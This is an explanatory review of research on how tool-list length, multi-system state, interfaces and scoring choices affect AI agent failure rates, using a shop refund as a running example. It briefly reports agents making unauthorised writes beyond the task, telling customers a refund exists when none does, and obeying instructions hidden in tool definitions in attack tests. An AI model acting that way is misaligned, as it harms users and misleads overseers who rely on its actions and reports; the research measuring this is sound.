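# How Tool Count, Environment Complexity and Interface Type Affect AI Agent Failure Rates

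## What an agent's working environment consists of and how its failures are counted

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing an action and seeing the result. Businesses use agents to repair code, answer customers and keep records up to date. How often an agent fails depends partly on the model and partly on the agent's surroundings: how many tools it is given, how many systems hold the data it must change, whether it acts through a screen or through structured calls, how dependable the outside services are, and whether it must deal with a person during the task. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of the research up to August 2026, treats an agent as a system made up of the model, the software that runs it, the environment it acts on, and the user or institution that gives it the job, so a score reflects all four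 together.

### One task through the loop

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to refund order 4417, note the refund on the customer's record, and email the customer. The model only produces text, so it needs software called a harness to supply tools, run the model's calls, and manage its context (the text the model reads before each step). A tool is an operation, such as "create refund" or "send email", that the agent can call by name with arguments. A tool definition is the text that gives the model a tool's name, purpose, and arguments.

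On the first pass, the model reads the request, the shop's refund rules and the tool definitions. It picks "get order" and fills in the order number. The harness runs the call and adds the result (item, price, payment method) to the context. This call doesn't change the state, which is everything stored in the systems an agent works on that its actions can read or change. On the second pass, the model picks "create refund" and fills in the order number and the amount. The harness runs the call, and the payment system records a refund, which changes the state. Two more passes update the customer record and send the email. Then the model writes a closing message instead of a tool call, and the harness ends the run.

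Tool count matters when an agent chooses which tool to use. The refund tool is easy to find among four tools but harder to find among two hundred, where nearly all are distractor tools, visible to the agent but not needed for the task. "Create refund" may be listed next to "create credit note" and "cancel order". Long lists build up easily because the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which servers offer tools to agents, lets a shop connect a whole catalogue of tools at once.

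The payment system, the customer database and the mail server each hold part of this small job's state. The agent has to pass the correct amount and customer from one to the next, and if the second step fails, nothing reverses the first.

The loop above used an API (application programming interface), through which programs send each other structured calls. Each call names an operation and its arguments, so the receiving service can check it against a fixed format before acting on it, as Zhu and Cai note. To make the same refund through a GUI (graphical user interface), the agent finds the order on a screenshot, clicks a button and types an amount into a box. Through a CLI (command-line interface), it types a command and reads whatever text comes back.

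If an outside service such as the payment provider accepts a refund request and then times out, the agent cannot tell whether the money moved, and a second attempt may refund the customer twice. If the customer has two recent orders and writes only "please refund my order", the agent should ask which one. In most tests, the answer comes from a simulated user, which is a language model playing the customer or colleague.

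### Judging a run by the state it leaves

An agent can tell a customer that a refund is on its way when no refund exists. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore separates the transcript, the full record of a run, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. Its refund example checks whether the ticket's status is "resolved" and the refund's is "processed". This is a final-state check, which judges a run by the state it leaves behind rather than the steps taken, so the agent can look up either the customer or the order first.

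*Agent-Diff* (2026) is a benchmark of tasks in workplace software such as Slack and Google Calendar. Its checking program copies every table before and after the run, then lists the records that were inserted, those that were deleted, and those that kept their key but changed in content. It compares these lists with the changes the task calls for. The refund job should produce one new refund, one updated customer record, one new email, and no other changes.

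Many checks don't test whether the agent did anything beyond the task. A check that only looks for the refund on order 4417 will pass an agent that also refunded order 4418. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) ran 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks and scored each run separately on whether it reached the goal and whether it stayed within what the user had authorised. The models reached the goal in 89.2% of runs, and 12.8% of those successful runs also contained an unauthorised write. Most of these came from deliberately ambiguous requests, where the benchmark counts any write before a clarifying question as a violation. On the 156 tasks with a clear request, the share was 4.1%, which is the fairer figure for a job like the refund. A model's goal rate was a poor guide to how often it made unauthorised writes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 reached the goal in 87.6% and 88.1% of runs,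 but 23.9% of DeepSeek's runs contained unauthorised writes, compared with 7.5% of GPT-5.4's.

Comparing the whole database catches the stray refund but still misses breaches of procedure. In *τ-bench*, a benchmark of customer-service tasks with simulated users, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) require the final database to match the one correct result exactly. They acknowledge that passing this check may be necessary but not sufficient for success, since an agent might process a return without the confirmation that the shop's policy requires. When the agent should refuse a request, the correct final state is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing can pass. An agent that stops immediately passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025).

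A check can also give the wrong result if it runs too early. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, replayed fixed tool calls against a service that applied a change up to a quarter of a second after acknowledging it. All 150 delayed cases counted as failures when scored the moment the run stopped, but as successes when scored after the change took effect. Because they added the delays deliberately, the result shows how this error can happen but not how common it is.

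*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) reports a timing fault in scoring. The τ-bench scoring function resets the database to work out the correct answer and never restores it. This does not affect τ-bench's own software, which does not read the database again afterwards. Chen's harness did read it again, so it graded the correct answer instead of the agent's work. When Chen replayed the 4,320 recorded runs on a clean database, the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5% and a different agent ranked first.

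### Success rates, partial credit and repeated runs

The failure rate is the share of runs that do not meet the task's success test, or one minus the success rate. If the agent issues the refund and updates the record but never sends the email, an all-or-nothing test gives it zero, while partial credit might give it two thirds. *When Agents Fail* (2026) uses both LOCA-Bench, which awards one point for the exact target state and otherwise nothing, and ClawMark, which allows partial credit. *EverydayBench* (2026) combines the two approaches: it adds up weighted component scores and passes a task at 85% or more, provided no component falls below a set minimum. Changing that threshold changes the failure rate even if the agents behave the same way. Partial credit helps show where agents stop, but it can understate risk, because a payment system and a customer database that disagree may be worse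 for the shop than a task the agent never started.

Models also vary from run to run, so an agent that completes a task once may fail it the next time. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k") to measure this. It is the chance that all k runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. For a single task with success probability p, it is p multiplied by itself k times. An agent that handles a refund correctly nine times in ten therefore has a 0.43 chance of handling it correctly eight times in a row (p = 0.9, k = 8). To estimate pass^k for a task from n recorded runs, c of them successful, they divide the number of ways to pick k runs from the c successes by the number of ways to pick k from all n. Nine successes in ten runs give 36/45, or 0.8, for k = 2. A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits a programmer who can keep the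 best of several attempts, but not a shop, because a later success doesn't recover money the agent has already sent.

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ widely on pass^k. If an agent has a 0.9 chance of success on each of two tasks, its pass^8 is 0.43. If another agent always succeeds on the first task and has a 0.8 chance on the second, its average is also 0.9, but its pass^8 is 0.58. Comparing pass^k with the average therefore shows whether failures are concentrated in certain tasks or spread across all of them.

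In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and passed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. If its chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, it would have passed only about 0.03% of them all 20 times. Its failures were concentrated in the other 52.5% of tasks, where it succeeded in just over a third of runs. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, succeeded in 51.7% of runs and solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but only 10.9% every time. A manager who found out which tasks each model reliably completes could give Claude Opus 5 a good share of the work, but Qwen3.8-27B only a few of the tasks.

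Pass^k assumes that runs do not affect one another. When Casheekar and Tangirala let pairs of runs share a service, the first run's late write changed the second run's result in 150 of 200 pairs. Pass^k can still be calculated from such runs, but it is no longer the chance of k independent successes.

The difference between two failure rates can be reported in percentage points, as a relative change or as an odds ratio, and each gives a different number. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the agent and the tasks fixed and changed only the model that played the customer. The success rate was 67.0% with one simulated user and 75.9% with another, a difference of 8.9 percentage points. In relative terms, success rose by 13%, while failure fell by 27%, from 33.0% to 24.1%. Some studies instead report an odds ratio, which is the odds of failure under one condition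 divided by the odds under another. In this case the odds ratio is (33.0/67.0) ÷ (24.1/75.9), or about 1.55, although the higher failure rate is only 1.37 times the lower. Relative changes look largest when the base rate is small. For example, a rise from 1% to 2% doubles the failure rate but adds one failure per hundred runs.

### How often an agent fails and what a failure costs

Suppose one agent at the shop omits the email in 10 out of 100 runs, and each omission costs one euro of staff time. Another refunds the wrong customer in 1 out of 100 runs, at a cost of 200 euros. The first agent fails ten times as often, but its failures cost the shop 10 euros over 100 runs, compared with 200 euros for the second.

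*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores safety by how often an agent breaks a rule and how severe the violations are. The score is one minus the product of the share of runs that break a rule and the average severity of those runs, with low severity counted as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. Medium violations in 2% of runs therefore lower the score as much as high-severity violations in 1%. The paper leaves this score out of its overall reliability average because an average can hide a rare disaster among many harmless runs. Across the 15 models tested, high-severity violations were rare in the newest ones, and the most frequent kind on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.

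A feature of the environment can affect how often an agent fails or how much harm each failure does. Choosing the wrong search tool wastes a step, while choosing "refund all orders" instead of "refund order" loses money. Most experiments measure only how often agents fail, so estimating the harm requires knowledge of the systems involved. The same knowledge is needed to estimate what auditors call inherent risk, the chance that a piece of work contains a serious error before any check is applied.

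### Why matched comparisons carry the most weight

Suppose agents fail 20% of the tasks on a benchmark with ten tools and 50% on a benchmark with a hundred. The extra tools may not explain the gap, because the tasks also differ, and usually so do the models, the harness and the scoring. Any of these differences can produce much or all of a gap that size.

The harness alone can shift a score noticeably. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-repair tasks, in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found that switching between τ-bench's four built-in harnesses changed one model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also examined a data-collection benchmark whose scoring program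 checked only the form of a submission, not its content, and gave invented records the same score as correct ones, 0.987. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, and fixing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points.

Task length is a subtler confounder, because tasks in richer environments often take more steps. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that makes each of four separate repairs with probability 0.8. If no repair becomes harder as part of the longer job, the agent should complete all four about 41% of the time (0.8 to the fourth power). Only a result well below 41%, such as 10%, would suggest that something besides the number of repairs was causing failures, and it would not show what. Similarly, a task spread over three systems may fail more often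 than a task in one system merely because it has three times as many steps.

A matched comparison removes these rival explanations by changing one feature of the environment while keeping the model, task, starting state and scoring the same. For instance, it might test a model on the refund job with ten tools and then with a hundred. Scores also vary by chance, so any difference has to be judged against that variation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 runs on a software-repair benchmark and found that the score from a single pass through the tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points even when nothing was changed.

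In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, in three harnesses on the same repair tasks, and reran unchanged setups as a control. On the hardest 45 tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning an unchanged setup. Single-run gaps between harnesses, like the one for Opus 4.5, are therefore weaker evidence of a harness effect, though this result does not show that they are all noise. The OpenCode harness trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one model but led one of them by 14 points with another, so an effect measured on a single model may shrink or reverse on another.

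By their figures, an experiment with 45 tasks detects a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks detects a difference of about 5 points four times in five. So a study of tool count that runs 50 tasks once each can easily miss an effect of 10 points.

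## The number of tools an agent can see

The refund of order 4417 needs four tools. If the shop connects its accounting, warehouse and marketing software to the agent through MCP, the agent may see several hundred tools, but the refund still needs only those four. Experiments consistently show that a long enough list raises the failure rate, but the size of the increase varies. Small models from 2024 failed about 10 percentage points more often when the list grew from 10 tools to 100. GPT-5.4, a stronger and later model, failed about 4 points more often when the list grew by 1,500 tools. The choice of model explains part of that gap, and the rest probably depends on how closely the extra tools resemble the right one.

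### How a longer list causes errors

Before each step, the harness normally puts every tool definition into the model's context. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) repeats an example from Anthropic in which 58 tools fill about 55,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) before the agent sees a request. The number of tools is only a rough guide to how much of the context they fill, because some definitions are much longer than others. In one experiment described below, 741 tools took up 120,000 tokens, or about 160 each. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) measured 120 network-management tools from Alibaba Cloud and got more than 166,000 tokens with some models, or nearly 1,400 each.

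If the tool definitions exceed the context window, the most text a model can read at once, the agent cannot start. Li, Song and colleagues could fit at most 125 of their tools into the 200,000-token window of Claude Opus 4.5, and 774 into the million-token window of Gemini 3 Flash. Alibaba's Security Center service alone has more than 900. Even lists well below the limit leave less room for the conversation and slow the model down. With 120 tools, Qwen3-MAX needed more than 100 seconds to choose a tool and fill in its arguments.

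The model then has to match the request to a definition. "Refund order 4417" fits "create refund", but also partly fits "create credit note", "cancel order" and "reverse payment". Every added tool is another possible partial match, and a wrong choice can go unnoticed because the call may still have valid arguments and return a normal-looking result. MCP lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive, which would help an agent avoid the worst mix-ups. But *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) found no such labels on 58.8% of the 2,766 tools in a random sample of working servers.

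The right tool's position in the list also matters, because models use some parts of a long text more reliably than others. In *LongFuncEval*, Kate, Pedapati and colleagues (2025) varied the right tool's position in lists of about 741 tools. ToolACE-8B, a small model, made the correct call 71% of the time with the tool in its best position and 28% in its worst. At these lengths, ToolACE-8B and several other models did better when the tool came late in the list, while Granite 3.1 8B did better when it was at either end than in the middle. GPT-4o's accuracy varied by about 9 percentage points. With models like these, connecting the same tool servers in a different order could change an agent's failure rate.

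Once it has chosen a tool, the model must write a call that the harness can run. With the longest lists, Mistral Large wrote "prime_factors" instead of "get_prime_factors", and sometimes worked through the arithmetic in prose without calling a tool. Kate and colleagues found that weaker models mostly made formatting errors like these, while stronger models' errors were usually well-formed calls to the wrong function or with the wrong arguments. Some models also become less likely to call any tool. Li, Song and colleagues found that the share of requests that produced no call rose from 8% to 19% as the list grew.

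A visible tool can also cause a failure even if the model never calls it. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) compared six models' answers to 500 queries with and without one related but unnecessary tool. Adding the tool reduced the share of queries they answered from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered 99.4% of the queries without the tool but only 23.4% with it. It called the tool in 7.8% of trials, so in most cases it neither used the tool nor answered. A successful tool call earlier in the conversation restored 410 of the 1,056 lost answers but caused the loss of 232 others. List length can't explain these failures, since the list held only one tool. This problem may mainly affect assistants that answer questions from their own knowledge, because a task like the refund can't succeed without tools.

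### Experiments on older models

Kate and colleagues ran the most systematic of the early experiments. They took 858 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test in which a model must produce the correct function call. For each request, they placed the correct function in a list of others from the same test, at one of five positions between 10% and 90% of the way down. The lists ranged from 49 tools (about 8,000 tokens) to 741 tools (120,000 tokens). A program compared the model's function name and arguments with the accepted answer.

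Accuracy fell by roughly 7% to 85%, depending on the model, excluding Mistral Large, whose output collapsed at the greatest length. On the simplest requests, GPT-4o was right 94% of the time with its best combination of length and position and 76% with its worst, so its failure rate quadrupled from 6% to 24%. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 93% to 22%. These were 2024-era models, so the figures are weak evidence of how current models would score, but they show that a model can accept a 120,000-token list without being able to use it reliably.

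*HumanMCP* (Laddha, Changbencharoen and colleagues, 2026) gave 500 requests to three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and asked them to pick the right tool from shorter lists of 10, 50 or 100. All three failed about 2% of the time with 10 tools and about 12% with 100. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only one tested with more tools, still failed only 12.6% of the time with 500, but 35% with 2,000, and most of that increase came after 1,000. A language model wrote all the requests. They imitate five kinds of user, from novices who describe a problem to experts who name the tool they want, but contain fewer typos and fragments than real messages.

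Li, Song and colleagues found a similar decline on ToolBench, a public collection of tools. Qwen3.6-Plus chose the right tool 92.4% of the time from a list of 15 and 78.2% of the time from a list of 640, so its failure rate nearly tripled.

All three studies scored one choice at a time, but the refund requires four choices. If each choice independently has a 12% chance of being wrong and the agent never recovers from an error, it completes 60% of such tasks (0.88 to the fourth power). If the chance is 2%, it completes 92%. In practice, an agent sees what each call returns and can try again, which should prevent some of these failures. Measuring how many remain requires running whole tasks and checking the final state.

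### Up to 1,500 irrelevant tools

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran that experiment in *GATEWAYBENCH*. They studied seven gateways, programs that sit between an agent and its MCP servers and provide access to all the servers' tools through one connection. Four of the gateways give the agent the full list of tools. The other three show it only a few discovery tools, which it uses to search the catalogue and load what it needs. Anthropic's tool search works on the same principle.

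The agents attempted 150 ordinary tasks, 50 each in customer management, finance and travel, and a program checked the final state. The researchers added 0, 500, 1,000 or 1,500 tools to each task from a pool of 11,118 real MCP tools. The added tools kept their real names, descriptions and arguments but had no working code, so calling one returned an error. A language model first removed any server whose tools overlapped with the subject of the task, so that every added tool was irrelevant. The researchers ran GPT-5.1 in two harnesses, the OpenAI Agents SDK and OpenClaw, and GPT-5.4 in only the first. The table gives the success rate in percent, averaged over the gateways of each type.

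| Model and harness | Tools shown | 0 added | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, OpenAI Agents SDK | All | 75.3 | 75.0 | 72.0 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.1, OpenAI Agents SDK | On demand | 47.5 | 41.1 | 42.9 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI Agents SDK | All | 87.2 | 87.2 | 86.7 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI Agents SDK | On demand | 85.1 | 86.0 | 85.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | All | 86.7 | 88.4 | 82.9 | 80.7 |
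| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | On demand | 71.8 | 68.2 | 70.5 | 68.0 |

When every tool was listed, the first 500 irrelevant tools did no measurable harm to any of the three agents. By 1,500 tools, GPT-5.1 had lost 10 points in the first harness and 6 in the second, and GPT-5.4 had lost 3.9. In a smaller trial on a different set of tasks, GPT-5.1 with one full-list gateway also did no worse when the number of irrelevant tools rose from 158 to 358, succeeding on 52.3% of tasks with 158 and 54.0% with 358.

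The averages combine very different results from gateways that pass on the same tools. With GPT-5.1 in the OpenAI harness, success fell by 18 points through the LiteLLM gateway and by 1.3 points through Agentgateway. The order of the tool list may be one reason. Across the three agents, success fell by an average of about 10 points with LiteLLM and Lunar MCPX, which sort the tools by server name, and by about 3.5 points with Agentgateway and AgentCore. This would match the position effects in older models, but the gateways differ in other ways, and Zheng and colleagues did not test order separately.

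When agents looked tools up on demand, the size of the catalogue hardly affected their success rates, and GPT-5.4's did not fall. GPT-5.1 struggled with the lookup itself. Even with no irrelevant tools, it succeeded on 47.5% of tasks when it had to find its tools and on 75.3% when it could see them all. It often skipped the search and called tools with invented names and arguments. Through Enkrypt, a gateway that requires several lookup steps in sequence, it completed only 23.3% of tasks. Hiding the list therefore protects a strong model from a large catalogue, but it can lower a weaker model's success rate far more than irrelevant tools would.

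Token use and running time rose much faster than the failure rate. With the full list, GPT-5.4's average context grew from 8,300 tokens per turn to 233,300, because the harness resends every tool definition at each step. With discovery tools, it grew from 9,100 to 12,600. The agent was faster with the full list at first, taking 21 seconds per task compared with 30 with discovery tools, but it was slower with 1,500 added tools, taking 64 seconds compared with 39. A shop might therefore have good reason to shorten the list even if the long one caused no more mistakes.

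Long tool lists also carry a security risk because the agent reads every definition, and an attacker can hide instructions in one. In Zheng and colleagues' attack tests, such instructions worked on GPT-5.4 in about half of cases when it saw the full list and in about 31% when it used discovery tools. However, adding irrelevant tools made these attacks slightly less successful.

Zheng and colleagues ran each of the 150 tasks only once per setting, so a single gateway's success rate has a standard error of about 3 points. Averaging the four gateways reduces the error. If all the runs were independent, GPT-5.1's 10-point fall would have a standard error of about 2.6 points and would be hard to attribute to chance. GPT-5.4's 3.9-point fall would have a standard error of about 2 points, which makes it borderline, and about three quarters of that fall comes from one gateway, Lunar MCPX. Zheng and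 colleagues also report that, with GPT-5.4, the full list beats the other design by 2.1 points with no added tools but trails it by 2.3 with 1,500. Both gaps are about one standard error, so the evidence for a reversal is weak.

The other weakness is that the researchers filtered out every tool related to the task. That was a sensible way to isolate the effect of length, but a shop's real catalogue will contain "create credit note" next to "create refund", so the results are a best case for a catalogue of a given size.

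### Separating length from near-duplicates

In the older experiments, longer tool lists were also more likely to include tools similar to the right one. Laddha and colleagues drew their irrelevant tools at random from a pool of about 2,800. If one tool in that pool is easily confused with the right one, the chance that it appears is 0.3% in a list of 10 tools, 3.5% in a list of 100, and 71% in a list of 2,000. Some of Gemini 2.0 Flash's drop in performance at 2,000 tools could therefore come from confusable tools rather than from length, but the experiment cannot show how much.

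The source of the tools matters too. Afsar counted two tools as near-duplicates if the wording of their names and descriptions scored at least 0.70 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. By that measure, 2.8% of real MCP tools had a near-duplicate, compared with 16.7% in the current version of BFCL. Kate and colleagues built their lists from an earlier version and removed only functions with identical names. Their lists may therefore have contained more similar functions than a real catalogue, including some that would have done the job but that the scoring program counted as wrong.

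Each near-duplicate pair that Afsar found among real tools came from the same server, where one developer had written families such as "list orders", "get order" and "create order". This suggests that connecting an unrelated server mostly makes the tool list longer, while connecting one large server also adds look-alikes. But the measure compares words rather than functions, so it would miss the overlap if the shop connected two payment providers and one offered "create refund" and the other "reverse charge".

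Some evidence from 2025 suggests that similar tools reduce an agent's success rate more than unrelated ones. *Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi and colleagues, 2025) turned questions about 11 databases into web services, roughly one per question, and showed the agent an average of 125 at a time. Many of these tools query the same tables in slightly different ways. The best agent, using GPT-4o, completed 50% of the tasks. When the researchers removed 90% of the tools, leaving about a dozen, it completed 71%. That 21-point difference is about twice what Laddha and colleagues measured between 10 and 100 mostly unrelated tools. But the two studies used different models, tasks and scoring, and removing tools shortened the list as well as leaving fewer similar tools, so similarity may not explain the larger difference.

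GPT-5.4 also did much worse on a company-style catalogue than on the filtered one. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (2026) measured whether it selected the right set of tools for requests the study classes as implicit. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of selected tools that were right) with recall (the share of right tools that it selected), fell from 58.2 with 51 tools to 42.1 with 584. Precision fell by 8 points and recall by 18, so the main problem was missing needed tools, not picking extra ones. Zheng and colleagues found no loss for the same model with 500 irrelevant tools. Overlap between the tools in an enterprise catalogue is a plausible reason for the difference, but so are the vaguer requests and the stricter measure, since an agent that misses a tool at first may still find it later in the task.

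A matched comparison would keep the number of tools fixed and replace unrelated tools with similar ones. The closest published work appears to be a 2025 paper by Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites that paper and work by Kate and colleagues as evidence that accuracy falls as catalogues grow or gain similar tools. These citations support the direction of the effect but don't establish its size.

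*Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (2026) builds look-alike tools by filling a template with different objects. Each template gives an average of nine tools that take the same arguments but do different jobs. The paper then pairs a request with a tool from the same family that accepts every detail in the request but cannot fulfil it. For the shop, a request to cancel an order could be paired with "cancel subscription", which takes the same customer number and date as "cancel order". Including these families in lists of a fixed length would separate the effect of similar tools from the effect of the number of tools.

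### Newer models

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 1,000 tasks with real MCP servers. In each task, the agent sees between 6 and 37 tools. It needs about 4 of them on average, and the other 11 are distractors from similar categories. The prompts never name a tool. The benchmark scores the agent's final answer against a list of facts, and a language model assigns each failed run one main cause.

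Choosing the wrong tool was a rare cause of failure for the newest models. It accounted for 10.0% of GPT-5.4's failures, 4.0% of GPT-5.5's and 1.7% of Claude Opus 4.7's. Given the pass rates, GPT-5.4 failed about 29 tasks in 1,000 this way, and Claude Opus 4.7 about 4. Malformed calls did not decline in the same way. They caused 11.8% of Opus 4.7's failures, or about 25 tasks in 1,000, which is about seven times as many as wrong tool choices caused on this benchmark. o3 Pro, an older reasoning model, called no tool at all in 40.1% of its failures.

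Bandi and colleagues' figures show that strong models usually cope with a dozen similar tools. The figures don't show how many failures those distractors add, because the team left running the tasks without them to future work. They also don't show what happens with several hundred tools.

The only result for a current model with long tool lists comes from a very small test. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) ran Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, on 10 tasks with 42, 200 and 2,000 tools. The model completed nine tasks with 42 tools and nine with 200, although it used nearly twice as many tokens per task with 200. With 2,000 tools it completed none, and more tasks would not have changed that, because the tool definitions no longer fit in its context. A setup that kept most definitions out of the context still completed nine tasks with 2,000 tools. Nine successes in ten are compatible with a true success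 rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%, so the test could easily have missed a moderate decline between 42 and 200 tools.

No comparable test has been published for the strongest current models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. But GPT-5.4 improved on GPT-5.1, and only a small share of Opus 4.7's failures came from choosing the wrong tool. This suggests that irrelevant tools would only slightly reduce the strongest models' performance, as long as the tools fit in their context. There is too little evidence to predict the same for look-alike tools.

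### When another tool helps

An agent will usually fail a task if the tool it needs has been removed. If the shop's agent has no "create credit note" tool, it fails every request for a credit note, however short its tool list is.

*Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) measured the benefit of adding one tool, the mathematics program SageMath. GPT-5.5 solved 67.7% of the problems without it and 75.2% with it. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 66.2% to 73.7%, and Opus 4.7 from 61.7% to 72.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained only 3 points because, with SageMath, it solved seven problems it had failed without it but failed three it had solved. Even a useful tool may cause some new failures, although these three could also be due to random variation between runs.

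A longer list of specific tools can also work better than a short list of general ones. Elder and colleagues built three sets of tools for the same databases. With seven general operations, such as "filter" and "sort", a GPT-4o agent needed an average of 2.7 calls to answer a question and completed 15% of tasks. With about 49 narrower tools, it still needed several calls and completed 12%. With 125 tools that each answered a question in one call, it had far fewer steps in which to go wrong and completed 50%. The questions were not identical across the three sets, so the comparison is not strictly matched, but the difference is large.

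Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Static Tools* that no fixed list of tools can be complete for science, because new problems call for calculations that nobody has written a tool for. Their agent searches its library for each step of a problem and writes a new tool if nothing there is similar enough. Their formula for the trade-off gives one point for each problem solved and subtracts a small penalty for each tool in the library, so a tool is worth having if it solves enough problems to outweigh the penalty. An agent with a command line can sometimes also write a missing operation itself.

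The same reasoning gives the shop a rough rule for when to add a tool. Adding one reduces failures overall if m × s is greater than (1 − m) × d, where m is the share of requests that need the new tool, s is the success rate on those requests once the tool is available, and d is the drop in the success rate on all other requests. The small models that Laddha and colleagues tested lost about 10 points over 90 extra tools, or about 0.11 points per tool. Afsar found that a typical MCP server offers eight tools, so such a model would lose about 0.9 points if the shop connected one. If s is 90%, connecting the server reduces failures overall once more than about 1% of requests need it. For GPT-5.4, which lost nothing with 500 irrelevant tools, the threshold is close to zero.

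The rule assumes that each new tool adds the same loss, which is unlikely if one of them closely resembles a tool the agent uses every day. It also counts all failures as equal, although one mistaken call to "refund all orders" could cost the shop more than hundreds of requests the agent could not fulfil.

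## Showing the agent a shortlist of tools

The shop can keep several hundred tools connected but show the agent only a few. A search program ranks the registry (every tool the agent may use) by how well each tool matches a request, and the agent chooses from the top K results, where K is often 5. Some harnesses search once, using the customer's message. Others give the agent a search tool to use whenever it needs another tool, as in the on-demand gateways that Zheng and colleagues tested.

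The ranking usually works in one of two ways. Keyword search, for which BM25 is the standard method, scores each tool by the words its definition shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. Embedding search turns the query and each tool definition into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then ranks the tools by how close their numbers are to the query's. It can match "give me my money back" with "create refund" even though they share no words.

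### Three factors in each tool call

For a step that needs one tool, the chance of success is a product of three factors:

P(success) = P(right tool shown) × P(chosen, given shown) × P(arguments right, given chosen)

Suppose the search puts "create refund" on the list 95% of the time, the model then picks it 93% of the time, and it fills in the right order number and amount 95% of the time. The whole step succeeds 84% of the time (0.95 × 0.93 × 0.95), so it fails about once in six attempts, even though each part succeeds at least 93% of the time.

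Showing every tool guarantees that the right one is in the list, so a shortlist reduces failures only if it prevents more wrong choices than it causes by leaving out the right tool. The small models that Laddha and colleagues tested chose correctly about 98% of the time from 10 tools and 88% from 100. For these models, a ten-tool shortlist would need to contain the right tool more than about 90% of the time (0.88 ÷ 0.98) to beat the full list of 100. The real threshold is probably higher, because a search picks the tools that best match the request, and those are harder to tell apart than ten random ones. GPT-5.4 lost no accuracy with 500 irrelevant tools, so a shortlist would do little to improve its choices.

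Raising K makes the right tool more likely to be on the list, but makes the model less likely to pick it when it is there. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* measured both effects on 120 requests and a registry of 370 functions, ranked by keyword search. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to pick exactly one function from the list. With one function shown, it was the right one 65.0% of the time, and the model could only pick that one. With five shown, the list included the right one 84.2% of the time, and the model picked it in 87.1% of those cases. The longer list was still better overall, with the model picking the right function for 73.3% of requests, up from 65.0%.

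A better search does not always make the final pick more accurate. In *Enrich-Retrieve-Rank* (2026), a first stage finds 15 candidate tools and a second stage picks one. On a large registry, about 70% of misses happened because keyword search left the right tool out of the 15. Switching to embedding search raised the share of requests with the right tool among the 15 from 54.9% to 62.5%, but the accuracy of the final pick rose only from about 39% to 40%.

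### Comparing a shortlist with chance

A coverage figure such as 90% means little without K, since a list of the whole registry always covers 100%. Bits-over-Random, a measure set out in *The 99% Success Paradox*, corrects for this by comparing the search with a random draw. If one tool out of N is right and a program draws K at random, every tool has the same chance of being in the draw, so the right one is there with probability K/N. The measure is the base-2 logarithm of observed success over random success:

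Bits-over-Random = log₂(P(observed) ÷ P(random)) = log₂(P(observed) × N ÷ K)

A search that always includes the right tool from a registry of 500 scores 7.4 bits at K = 3, because it does 167 times better than the random success rate of 0.006. At K = 100, random success is 0.2, and the same perfect coverage scores only 2.3 bits. Each doubling of K lowers the score by one bit unless coverage also rises. Coverage above 50% can't double, so it can't rise enough to offset the whole bit.

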